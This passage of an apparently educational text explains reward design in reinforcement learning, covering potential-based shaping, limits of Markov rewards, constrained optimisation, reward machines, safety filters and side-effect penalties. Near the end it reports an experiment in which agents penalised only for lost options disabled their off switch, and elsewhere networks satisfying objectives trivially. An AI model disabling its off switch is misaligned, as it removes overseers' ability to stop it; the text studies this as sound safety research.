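| Move | Original reward | With the plain bonus | With a bonus that the agent pays back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the goal | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
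| Both steps together | −2 | 1 | −2 |

With the plain bonus, the bicycle gains a net reward of 1 each time it goes forward and back, so without a time limit it can always increase its total reward by delaying its arrival. Subtracting the bonus of 3 whenever it retreats makes the net reward for going forward and back −2, the same as before the designer added the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher in more promising states. On a move from s to s′ the agent receives the extra reward

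F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the task. To see what this does to the return, add up the extra rewards along an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later potential except the last. After T steps the sum has collapsed, or telescoped, to

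γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent starts, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

The best potential for each state would be the return that an ideal agent could expect from it. Designers do not know this number, but physical knowledge helps them estimate it. In one of Klassen's examples, an agent crosses a grid with a reward of −1 per step, and each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. A reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the expected return. If a wall divides the room, the distance should be measured along the route through the door, because the agent cannot pass through the wall. If the designer measures straight through the wall by mistake, the agent may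 waste a lot of time pressed against it, but going through the door remains the best policy.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain why a mistake in the potential does no lasting harm. Many reinforcement learning algorithms store an estimate of the return for each action in each state. Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them that starts with the potential added to its estimates. The potential therefore works as a first guess, which experience can correct.

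### Why a preference cannot take this form

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which behavior is best, so it is safe for hints but useless for preferences. In the earlier example of the room, the straight path returns 6 and breaks the vase, while the detour returns 2. Suppose the designer sets the potential at 5 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. A robot that breaks the vase loses 5 at that moment. A robot that keeps the vase whole also loses 5, on its last step, because the potential has to be zero at the end of the episode. The straight path now returns 1 and the detour −3, so the gap is still 4 and the robot still breaks the vase.

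The designer could leave the potential at 5 when an episode ends with the vase whole. The detour would then return 2 and the straight path 1, so the robot would spare the vase. However, the extra reward would now depend on how the episode ended, so it would no longer be guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. It would be an ordinary penalty, whose size is hard to choose.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to the reward that is not potential-based can alter which policy is best, apart from rescaling the whole reward or adding a constant to it. A common-sense term meant to change the agent's choices therefore comes without the guarantee. A designer should first decide which kind of term to write, since many pieces of advice could be either. For example, "keep away from the wall" may be a hint that walking into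 walls wastes time, or a request to avoid damaging the paint.

### One body of knowledge for several tasks

Hints about an environment can be useful for many tasks in it. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking a language model for general knowledge about an environment without telling it the task. Its examples include avoiding walls in a grid world and getting food in a survival game.

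The researchers first let an agent explore only to find unfamiliar states. A program described pieces of the agent's experience in words, and the language model responded in one of three ways. It wrote code to calculate a potential (similar to the reward code that language models write for single tasks), chose the better of two five-step excerpts, or suggested goals that the agent might be pursuing. The researchers turned each kind of response into a potential function and reused it to train agents on separate tasks.

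In Minigrid, a collection of grid worlds, one kind of task was to go to a particular object. The exploration data came from tasks whose targets were never keys or purple objects, yet the same knowledge also sped up learning when the target was a key or something purple. It also helped when the agent had to visit two objects in order or pick up an object. The rival methods could hardly solve the two-object task. Performance was also measured after 2 million steps on maps from 20 to 30 cells wide. Most rivals did much worse on the larger maps, while all three versions of Zhang and colleagues' method still learned efficiently.

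They also tested the preference and goal versions on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, with a separate task for each achievement. Both versions beat the competing methods on most of these tasks, and clearly so on those that required a particular sequence of actions, such as making a wooden pickaxe. They could not test the code version there because Crafter's observations are images. In Minigrid, the code version was less stable than the other two on some tasks, and its performance dropped the most when the researchers replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5.

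The curves average only five training runs. The new tasks also closely resembled the old ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about reuse in a very different environment. It shows that knowledge obtained once can speed up several tasks in the same world. Because the knowledge enters through a potential, it affects how fast the agent learns but doesn't change its goals. In a Crafter task that rewards only the pickaxe, a hint to eat will help the agent find food if eating helps it make the pickaxe. The best policy would still be to go hungry if that let the agent make the pickaxe sooner.

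The guarantee also covers only the best policy, not the policy an agent has when training stops. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a bad potential can slow learning, and an agent with limited training may end up with a worse policy than it would have found without it.

### Physical laws as a training objective

Physical laws can be the main training objective when the program's task is to describe the world. In *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, Stewart and Ermon (2016) trained networks to locate objects in video. Instead of having a person label each training image with the right answer, as is normally done, they gave the network a law that the right answers must obey. This is supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, because the networks make predictions about images and take no actions.

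In the first experiment, the researchers filmed a pillow being thrown, in 65 clips with 602 images in total. The network had to output the pillow's height in each image. Gravity makes the height of a thrown object follow a parabola over time, and the curvature of that parabola is the same for every throw. Training penalised the network for the distance between its heights for five successive images and the closest parabola with that curvature. On new images, the network's heights had a correlation of 90.1% with heights measured by hand. A network trained on the hand-measured heights reached 94.5%, and random outputs would have scored about 12.1%.

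In the next experiment, the network tracked a person walking across the picture, and the law was that people walk at a roughly constant speed. This law alone was not enough, because a network that gives the same position for every image obeys it perfectly, with a constant speed of zero. Stewart and Ermon found that the network always learned this trivial solution unless they prevented it. The falling pillow had not caused this problem because a constant height has no curvature and so violates the law of gravity.

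To keep the network from predicting the same position in every frame, the researchers rewarded it for spreading out its positions within each clip. But the network could then increase its reward without limit by making the positions more extreme, so they also penalised positions outside the range from 0 to 10. They gave the range penalty a weight of 0.8 and the spread bonus 0.6, so that stretching the positions beyond the range would not increase the total reward. With both terms, the correlation with the true positions was 95.4% after the researchers rescaled the outputs to fit each clip.

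A network trained on labels scored only 80.5% in the same test. This is weak evidence that training with physics works better than training with labels, because there were just 11 clips and the label-trained network had largely memorised its training images, on which it scored 99.8%. Stewart and Ermon expected a network trained well on labels to be nearly perfect.

Their third experiment replaced the physical law with a logical rule. The network had to recognise two video game characters, Peach and Mario, in pictures where Mario appeared whenever Peach did. The network could satisfy this rule by reporting both characters in every picture, so the researchers added three more terms. One required the same answer when the picture was flipped, and the other two required varied answers. Learning failed if they removed any of the three. They also had to make the network identify each character from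 a single small region of the picture, because otherwise it could satisfy every term while mixing up the meanings of its two answers.

The constant position resembles the robot that stays put to avoid a large vase penalty. Both objectives rule out some bad outcomes but can easily be satisfied without doing the task. Stewart and Ermon acknowledge that designing the extra terms can take a lot of time, but unlike labelling, this work does not grow with the number of images.

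The law of gravity was useful in training because the network could output a series of heights that no real pillow would follow. Physical laws are much less useful in an agent's reward. If a simulator's contact code is correct, a robot's hand never enters the table, so a penalty for entering it is zero under every policy. If the code is wrong, the penalty discourages only the violations it detects.

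Knowledge of physics can be more useful in the policy update than in the reward when it concerns what the robot attempts. For example, a robot may try to lift an object with a grip too weak to hold it against gravity. *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty for such attempts to the policy update and leaves the task reward unchanged. This can discourage weak grips before the robot has dropped many objects. But these penalties do not cancel over an episode as potential-based rewards do, so an inaccurate one could teach the robot to avoid a grip that would have worked.

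## Can background rules be kept apart from the reward?

A preference such as sparing the vase has to change what the agent chooses, so neither a better simulator nor a potential can supply it. A designer can state it separately from the reward, for example as a limit, a required order of steps, or a filter on the robot's actions. The reward hypothesis, formulated by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If this is true, a designer could always turn a separate rule back into reward, so stating it separately would never be necessary.

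### Tasks that no reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. They imagined a designer who has a task in mind and can convey it to an agent only through such a reward. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible sequences of states and actions. They proved that each of these three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

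One of their smallest examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. In a household version, a robot visits the bedroom and then the kitchen. In each room it can open the window or leave it shut. The owner wants exactly one window open and does not mind which. If the state records only which room the robot is in, the reward consists of four numbers:

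| Room | Open the window | Leave it shut |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | a | b |
| Kitchen | c | d |

Without discounting, the two acceptable plans return a + d and b + c. The two unacceptable plans, opening both windows and leaving both shut, return a + c and b + d. Each pair of returns adds up to a + b + c + d, so no choice of the four numbers can make both acceptable plans return more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting multiplies c and d by γ, but the two sums are still equal.

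The owner could settle for one acceptable plan and give the robot a reward of 1 for opening the bedroom window and 1 for leaving the kitchen window shut. This works until the bedroom window jams. The robot is still rewarded for leaving the kitchen window shut, so it does that and no window is open.

So the theorem mainly affects designers who want to leave the agent a choice. Another of Abel and colleagues' examples matters even less in practice, because its good and bad policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. To find out how common the problem is, the researchers drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random sets may not resemble what people want, so these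 shares are weak evidence about household chores.

Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They tried it on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. Under the two acceptable policies, an agent next to the fire moved only in safe directions and relied on slips to make progress. An agent trained with the algorithm's reward quickly learned one of these policies, while the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. But the algorithm needs a full description of the environment and a list of acceptable policies, which a designer of a household robot would not have.

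A task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. This result is relevant to the idea of a common-sense reward shared across many tasks and environments.

### Adding memory to the state

In the window example, the reward fails because the robot has no record of the bedroom window when it reaches the kitchen. The designer can add that record by splitting the kitchen state in two, depending on whether the bedroom window is open. A reward of 1 for leaving the kitchen window shut if the bedroom window is open, and for opening it if the bedroom window is shut, then gives both acceptable plans a return of 1 and both unacceptable plans a return of 0. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) report in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that later work by Abel and others resolves the two-state example by enriching the state in this way.

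Bowling and colleagues also worked out which preferences a Markov reward can express. They consider preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. A Markov reward with a suitable discount exists exactly when these preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. The fifth, which is new, requires roughly that adding the same first step to two histories may weaken the preference between them but never reverse it. The window owner's preferences violate this axiom, because opening the bedroom window first reverses the preference about the kitchen.

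If only the new axiom fails, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the whole history, which can be a lot to remember. A robot that must track one yes-or-no fact about each of ten windows has 1,024 combinations to distinguish at every location. The designer therefore has to decide which facts about the past are worth recording.

Memory does not help when preferences violate the older axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal that limits the average of some unwanted quantity can violate two of them, independence and continuity. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for three such difficult classes of task: multi-objective, risk-sensitive, and "modal" tasks, the last of which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

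### Limits instead of weights

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward for the task and adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. The problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C₁(π) ≤ d₁, …, J_C_K(π) ≤ d_K

Here J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C_k(π) is its expected total of cost k, and d_k is the limit on that cost.

In the earlier room with the 8-step detour, the straight path returned 6 before any penalty but broke the vase, while the detour returned 2. Suppose the owner sets a limit of 0.1 broken vases per delivery on average. The best policy is to go straight in 10% of deliveries and take the detour in the rest, for an average return of 2.4. No fixed penalty makes this policy the only best one, because the robot always goes straight if the penalty is below 4 and always takes the detour if it is above 4, and at exactly 4 every mixture of the two is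 equally good.

The example also shows that a limit on average breakages still permits deliberate ones. The robot breaks as many vases as the limit allows because each breakage saves steps. An owner who wants no deliberate breakages has to set the limit to zero.

The Lagrangian method, a standard way of solving such problems, combines the return and the limits in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ₁(J_C₁(π) − d₁) − … − λ_K(J_C_K(π) − d_K)

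Each λ_k is a multiplier, which serves as the weight on cost k and cannot fall below zero. The designer sets the limits, and the algorithm finds the multipliers by repeating three steps:

1. It trains the policy for a while with the reward R − λ₁C₁ − … − λ_K C_K.
2. It runs the policy and measures the average of each cost.
3. It adds η(J_C_k − d_k) to each multiplier, where η is a small step size, and replaces any negative result with zero.

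A multiplier therefore rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under it. The table shows the vase example with η = 1, assuming the robot finds the best plan in every round and takes the detour when there is a tie.

| Round | Multiplier | Robot's plan | Vases broken | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Straight | 1 | +0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | Straight | 1 | +0.9 |
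| 5 | 3.6 | Straight | 1 | +0.9 |
| 6 | 4.5 | Detour | 0 | −0.1 |
| 11 | 4.0 | Detour | 0 | −0.1 |
| 12 | 3.9 | Straight | 1 | +0.9 |

From then on, the robot goes straight in one round out of ten, which meets the limit exactly. The multiplier stays near 4, the threshold that the designer no longer has to calculate. In a different room, training would produce a different multiplier for the same limit.

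During training, then, the rule is still a penalty in the reward. It is separate only in the specification, where the designer now writes a limit instead of a weight.

The method does not solve the problem in the room with the 12-step detour, where a clean delivery returned −2 and staying put returned 0. The multiplier rises to about 6 there, and the robot mostly stays put.

### Turning a limit into a rate

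It can be hard to choose a limit when the cost has no natural scale. Roy and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers first had to train an agent without constraints just to learn what costs were typical. Their own method uses 0-or-1 indicators of behaviour, like those in the penalty formula, as its only costs. The average of such a cost over N steps is the share of steps with that behaviour:

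(1/N) × (I₁ + I₂ + … + I_N)

A designer who wants the agent to stay off lava 99% of the time sets the limit at 0.01. To require a behaviour instead of forbidding it, the designer swaps the ones and zeros.

These rates are measured per step, which works better for lava than for vases. A robot that breaks one vase in a 100-step episode does so on only 1% of its steps, so a 1% limit on breaking vases would allow one broken vase in every episode. The designer would instead have to count the steps on which a vase lies broken, or measure breakages per episode.

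Roy and colleagues made two further changes to keep training stable when there are many limits. The first deals with multipliers that grow too large. If the agent takes a long time to discover how to obey a rule, the multiplier keeps rising and eventually causes huge, erratic changes to the policy. They therefore calculated the multipliers from underlying parameters z_k as

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

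where a₀ is a constant. The multipliers and the weight on the task reward, λ₀, now always add up to 1. To test this, the researchers required a simulated agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, for 7.5 million steps and then replaced the rule with a feasible one. With ordinary multipliers, performance collapsed. With normalised ones, training remained stable.

But normalisation can leave the task reward with almost no weight. With five limits, a₀ = 0 and every z_k at 0, its weight is one sixth. If the agent violates all five limits long enough to raise each z_k to 3, that weight falls to about 1%.

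Roy and colleagues address this with a bootstrap constraint, which requires the agent to succeed at its task, for example in 99% of episodes, and has its own multiplier. The task reward gets its usual weight or the success multiplier, whichever is larger. While the agent keeps failing, the success multiplier rises and the task reward regains influence. In the room with the 12-step detour, staying put would violate a success requirement, so the designer would not have to raise the delivery reward by hand.

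The main experiments used the same simulated arena as the search over penalty weights, with up to five rules. Agents had to look at a marker, avoid lava, keep enough energy, obey a speed limit and stay on the ground at least 60% of the time. With one rule at a time, agents learned to satisfy the rule and solve the task within 3 million steps. With all five rules, agents trained for 10 million steps obeyed the rules but failed the task completely. When the success requirement was added, agents obeyed the rules and solved the task, and the bootstrap version learned much faster.

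In a larger world with buildings, uneven ground and devices that launched it into the air, an agent satisfied four rules and reached its goals after up to 50 million steps. Roy and colleagues required success in only 80% of episodes in this world.

These results are better than those of the 343 penalty settings that all failed on three rules, but each of those agents trained for only 3 million steps. Longer training cannot be the whole explanation, since the agents without a success requirement also trained for 10 million steps and failed. It also helped that the agents could observe how often each behaviour had occurred so far in the episode, a small memory of the kind that the window robot lacked. The method allows violations during learning, so it suits a video game character better than a robot that practises in someone's home.

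### Physical limits on legged robots

Engineers who train walking robots already know many limits in physical units, such as the largest torque a motor should produce. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for several legged robots with different body shapes on difficult terrain. Moving much of the specification into constraints left them only one reward coefficient to tune. The controllers performed well in simulation and on real robots. Kim and colleagues also found the constraints easier to interpret and to carry over to other robots.

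*CaT* (2024) uses a simpler method. When the robot exceeds a limit, training treats the episode as over with some probability, which lowers the robot's expected future reward. In a simulated test on flat ground, robots trained this way walked better and stayed within torque limits better than those trained with N-P3O, a more complex constrained algorithm. A real robot trained with the method climbed over each obstacle on a parkour course, using a height map of the terrain.

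When the researchers enforced every limit strictly, learning failed completely, because an untrained robot can hardly move without breaking one.

Constraints can also describe the task itself. One version of *CaT* specified the walking task entirely through constraints and still learned agile movement. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) proposes training robots without a reward function.

### Rules about the order of steps

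A limit on an average cannot easily express "collect the parcel before going to the kitchen". Reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, handle such tasks by adding a small, carefully chosen memory to the state. The machine has a few states of its own and moves between them when certain events occur. For example, a robot has to collect a parcel and take it to the kitchen, with a standing rule that it must not break a vase:

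| Machine's state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel not collected | Robot picks up the parcel | Carrying | 0 |
| Carrying | Robot reaches the kitchen | Finished | 10 |
| Parcel not collected, or carrying | A vase breaks | Rule broken | 0 |
| Rule broken | Anything | Rule broken | 0 |

The agent observes both the room and the machine's state, so the reward is Markov again. The agent earns nothing for reaching the kitchen without the parcel.

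The standing rule works without a penalty weight. A robot that breaks the vase forfeits the delivery reward, so a delivery that leaves the vase intact is always better than one that breaks it, however long the detour. If the detour carries a 30% risk of an accident, the robot still takes it, because staying put earns nothing, the same as breaking the vase. But once a vase has broken, the robot has no reason to finish the delivery or avoid breaking another. A designer who cares about the second vase needs more machine states, and probably a numerical penalty for each breakage.

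In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) add memory by dividing a long task into subtasks and using two rewards. The high-level reward, r_H(o⁻, s, o), scores the choice of subtask o in state s after the previous subtask o⁻. The low-level reward, r_L(s, o, a), scores each action a during that subtask. A rule such as "deliver all the supplies of one type before starting on another" belongs in the high-level reward, while "keep away from the stool while carrying an egg" belongs in the low-level one.

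They compared this design with a single "flat" reward that depended only on the current state and action. A language model wrote 24 candidate rewards of each type for every environment. The table gives the share of agents that achieved the best possible total score, counting only candidates that still allowed the agent to complete its task.

| Simulated task | Flat reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|
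| Collecting rescue supplies | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Moving apples and eggs to a sink | 0% | 62.5% |
| Making a salad in a set order | 10.0% | 92.9% |

For the rescue and sink tasks, this is partly the window problem again, since the flat reward had no access to the previous subtask. Adding the last delivered item to the state would have fixed that. The salad task is therefore more informative. A flat reward could in theory have captured the right chopping order, but only one candidate did, because the vegetable being cut had to be identified from coordinates.

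The stool rule shows how a badly written reward can do harm. The flat rewards penalised closeness to the stool only at the moment the agent picked up or put down an egg. Agents trained on them scored −35.2 on avoiding the stool, compared with −23.4 for agents with no such rule and −3.8 for agents with the two-level reward.

Thirty people without expert knowledge also rated videos from the rescue and salad tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. In the rescue task, the two-level agents averaged 4.64 overall, compared with 3.46 for the flat agents. For following the chopping order in the salad task, they averaged 4.47, compared with 1.70. Both types of agent did about equally well at avoiding dangerous areas while carrying supplies, because the state already showed what they were carrying. All of these results come from simulation, and a ready-made list of subtasks is rarely available in a real kitchen.

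### Filters that override actions

A rule can also act outside the learning process, through a shield, which is a program between the policy and the robot's motors. The shield uses a model of the environment to check whether a proposed action could lead to a forbidden state, or to a state from which the robot could no longer avoid one. If so, it substitutes a permitted action. A robot about to step into the vase would wait or step sideways instead, even on the first day of training.

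For continuous movement, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a number h that is positive in safe states and reaches zero at the boundary of the forbidden ones. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. If h is the distance to the vase in metres and α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 2 metres per second from 2 metres away and at 0.5 from half a metre. When the policy requests 1 metre per second at half a metre, the filter reduces it to 0.5. The permitted speed falls to zero as the robot reaches the vase.

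A filter needs an accurate model of the environment to guarantee that it enforces a preference. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) note in *HPRS* that earlier work on driving with barrier functions assumed perfect knowledge of how the environment behaves. If the model treats a vase as a fixed post, the filter may permit a nudge that topples it. The filter also leaves the policy's goals unchanged, so a robot that gets more reward for taking the straight path may keep steering towards the vase and hit it whenever somebody switches the filter off.

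### Ranking rules by importance

A designer may be able to rank rules by importance without knowing how much weight to give each one. Berducci and colleagues divide requirements into safety, target and comfort, in that order. In their example, a car drives on a track with walls. The safety rule is never to hit a wall, and the target is to finish a lap in a given time. Five comfort rules cover the car's position on the track, its minimum and maximum speed, its steering angle and the smoothness of its controls.

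A program scores how well the current state satisfies each requirement, from 0 to 1, and combines the scores in a potential:

Φ = S + S·T + S·T·(C₁ + C₂ + … + C₅)

Here S is the score for safety, T for the target and C₁ to C₅ for comfort, and the designer chooses no weights for them. Halfway round the track, with S at 1 and T at 0.5, each fully satisfied comfort rule adds 0.5. If the car hits a wall, S is 0 and the other scores add nothing.

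The extra reward at each step is based on the change in Φ, so it is potential-based shaping. Berducci and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the best policy for an underlying reward that covers only the target, in episodes that end as soon as the car violates a safety rule, so comfort along the way can't change which policy is best either. Yet in their experiments, agents trained with the comfort rules drove and walked more comfortably than agents trained without them. The proof doesn't explain this gain. The rules may have steered agents with limited training towards comfortable policies among those that were nearly as good, or discounting during training may have prevented the extra rewards from cancelling exactly.

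The researchers tested the method on eight simulated tasks, running 500 test episodes for each. In one task, a cart balancing a pole had to let the pole tip to pass under an obstacle, giving up comfort to reach its target. The ranked reward performed close to the best method on every task, in a comparison that included rewards hand-written by experts. Methods that added up the requirements with fixed weights were sensitive to the choice of weights and did badly on harder tasks such as two-legged walking. Methods that turned the whole specification into one logical formula produced agents that were either reckless or too cautious to finish.

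Policies trained this way also drove physical one-tenth-scale cars smoothly around a laboratory track and followed another vehicle safely. But the largest task had only seven requirements, and Berducci and colleagues cite an estimate that autonomous driving involves more than 200 rules.

### What the designer still has to decide

All of these methods need someone to write the predicates, the tests that determine whether a vase is broken or a car is too close to a wall. If the test overlooks a chipped vase, constraints, reward machines and shields miss it just as a penalty does. Researchers have tried to learn constraints from demonstrations and to have language models propose safety rules, but the resulting rules still need tests that work.

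Rules can also be impossible to satisfy together. In Berducci and colleagues' driving example, a car that always stays above a minimum speed and below a maximum steering angle cannot take a sharp bend, so it hits the wall. Ranking resolves this conflict by sacrificing comfort, but it does not help when two safety rules conflict, since they have the same rank. In such a case, a Lagrangian method has no solution to find, and the multipliers of the conflicting rules keep rising. A designer who monitors the multipliers may at least notice which rules conflict, which a failed run with fixed penalties would not reveal.

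Finally, a hard rule works much better for "never break the vase" than for "waste little electricity". Suppose the owner limits the robot to 1 kilowatt-hour per chore. A robot that could do the job with 0.2 kilowatt-hours has no reason not to use 0.9 if that saves a few seconds. On a day when the chore needs 1.1, the robot must leave it unfinished, although most owners would gladly pay for the extra 0.1. The owner wants the robot to save electricity whenever the saving is worth more than the delay, and several limits at different levels would only approximate that. To express it, the reward needs a penalty for each kilowatt-hour used, and somebody has to choose the size of that penalty.

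## Can an agent infer the preferences nobody stated?

Penalties, limits and filters all require someone to write down a preference, but an agent may also be able to infer some of the preferences its designer left out. Researchers have tried three sources of evidence: the observation that needless changes tend to be bad, the state in which people have left their surroundings, and the reward the designer wrote. Using each source requires an assumption about people, and the inference fails where that assumption is false.

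### Caution by default

A cautious robot can spare a vase without any information about vases in particular. It needs a measure of how much it has changed the world, which the designer subtracts from the task reward. Krakovna and colleagues write the reward for each step as

r(s, a) − β · d(x; b)

Here x is the state the agent has brought about, b is a baseline state, d measures the deviation between them, and β is a weight. The designer must choose a baseline and a deviation measure instead of listing unwanted changes.

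The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. Nothing can restore the starting state once the diner eats the sushi, so agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt, although this brought them no closer to their goal. The researchers call this behavior "interference".

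The designer can prevent interference by comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The diner then eats the sushi in both cases, so the meal adds no penalty. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another test, the agent earned a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

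Krakovna and colleagues therefore favoured a stepwise baseline, which compares the outcome of the agent's last action with what would have happened if it had done nothing instead. The agent is then penalised for moving the vase only once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), describes a case where this baseline fails. A robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, a broken vase is what will happen by default, so closing the door does not reduce its penalty. The 2020 paper therefore recommends comparing with inaction from the start of the episode.

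Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo something the robot did, but people want only the first. The choice of baseline alone cannot distinguish them. A measure that ignores reversible changes avoided the problem with the vase, because the robot was never penalized for moving it and so had no reason to put it back.

"Doing nothing" can also be a poor standard. If a robot is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so spilling coffee over the seats would count as harmless by comparison.

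### Measuring lost options

One way to measure deviation is to check whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. However, a penalty based on this measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. A robot that has to break an egg for an omelette could then set fire to the kitchen without any further penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues instead proposed relative reachability, which counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

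d(x; b) = average over all states s of max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

In the simplest version, R(x; s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it cannot. Suppose a robot can stand in ten places in a room with two vases, each either whole or broken. That makes 40 states, and the robot can reach all of them while both vases are whole. Breaking one vase leaves 20 within reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both leaves 10, for a penalty of 0.75. Each additional broken vase adds less to the penalty. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking ten brings the penalty to 0.999, so breaking the other ninety adds almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, but somebody would have to supply those weights.

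In the test where a box blocks the way, relative reachability led the agent to push the box aside instead of into a corner. The researchers chose β separately for each penalty and environment, using the hidden score that recorded the designer's true preferences. A designer who had not thought of the side effect would not have that score. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is impractical in environments much larger than these grids.

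Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a related penalty that is easier to scale up. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn other, auxiliary rewards:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × (|Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Q_n(s, a) − Q_n(s, ∅)|)

Q₁(s, a) is the best return the agent could get under the first auxiliary reward after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The auxiliary rewards do not have to resemble anything people want, because wrecking something usually makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the ones people care about.

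Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. Its cells live, die and spread by fixed rules, so a small disturbance can grow. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns in marked places, while a separate score measured damage to green patterns, which the reward did not cover. The penalty used a single auxiliary reward, which came from a network trained to compress the agent's view into one number. On the task where new cells appeared at random, the agent earned 111% as much reward as an ordinary agent and caused 39% as many side effects.

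On the three other tasks, side effects ranged from about 28% to 75% of the ordinary agent's, and on one task the agent also earned less reward. All the scores come from the levels the agents trained on. Turner and colleagues were surprised that four or eight auxiliary rewards did not help, since a larger number had worked better in earlier, smaller tests, so it is not yet fully clear why the method works.

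### Why caution blocks changes people want

These penalties measure change or lost options, not whether anybody minds them. Many chores require irreversible changes, such as cooking food or using up a battery. An agent will still make a change if the task reward for it outweighs the penalty. But if the designer forgot to mention a useful change, the agent has no reason to make it, and the penalty discourages it. With a large enough λ, Turner and colleagues' agent stopped moving.

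Their formula also penalises gains, because it counts any difference in what the agent could achieve. A robot that repairs a broken lift may receive as large a penalty as one that breaks a working lift. Penalising only losses would solve this, but Krakovna and colleagues found a drawback when they gave an agent the chance to disable its off switch. With inaction as the baseline, agents penalised for any difference left the switch alone, but those penalised only for losses disabled it, presumably because staying on increased their options.

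The 2020 paper gives a clearer reason for preserving options: people may want the robot to do something else afterwards. If it breaks the vase, for example, it can't put flowers in it later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore rewarded agents for remaining able to reach randomly chosen goals, excluding those that would have become impossible anyway. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, the exact version of this reward ran out of memory, but an agent with a learned version caused about 1 side effect per episode, compared with 3 for an ordinary agent.

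They drew the future goals uniformly from all possible states, so a room full of broken crockery, which nobody is likely to ask for, counted as much as a tidy one. Learning which future tasks are likely would require information about people.

### The state of a room as evidence

An agent can infer some unstated preferences from the state of a room that people have been using. An intact vase, for example, suggests that they have been avoiding it. Shah and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP).

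RLSP assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting in the room for T steps before the robot arrives. Her reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, such as the number of broken vases, and θ stands for the unknown weights. She usually picks actions that serve this reward and chooses almost at random when the options are about equally good. The robot observes only the final state, s₀, so it has to consider every past that could have led there:

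p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋T) · π(a₋T | s₋T, θ) · P(s₋T₊₁ | s₋T, a₋T) · … · P(s₀ | s₋₁, a₋₁)

The sum runs over all sequences of earlier states and actions. Each term multiplies the probability of the first state by the probability π of each of Alice's choices and the probability P of each result.

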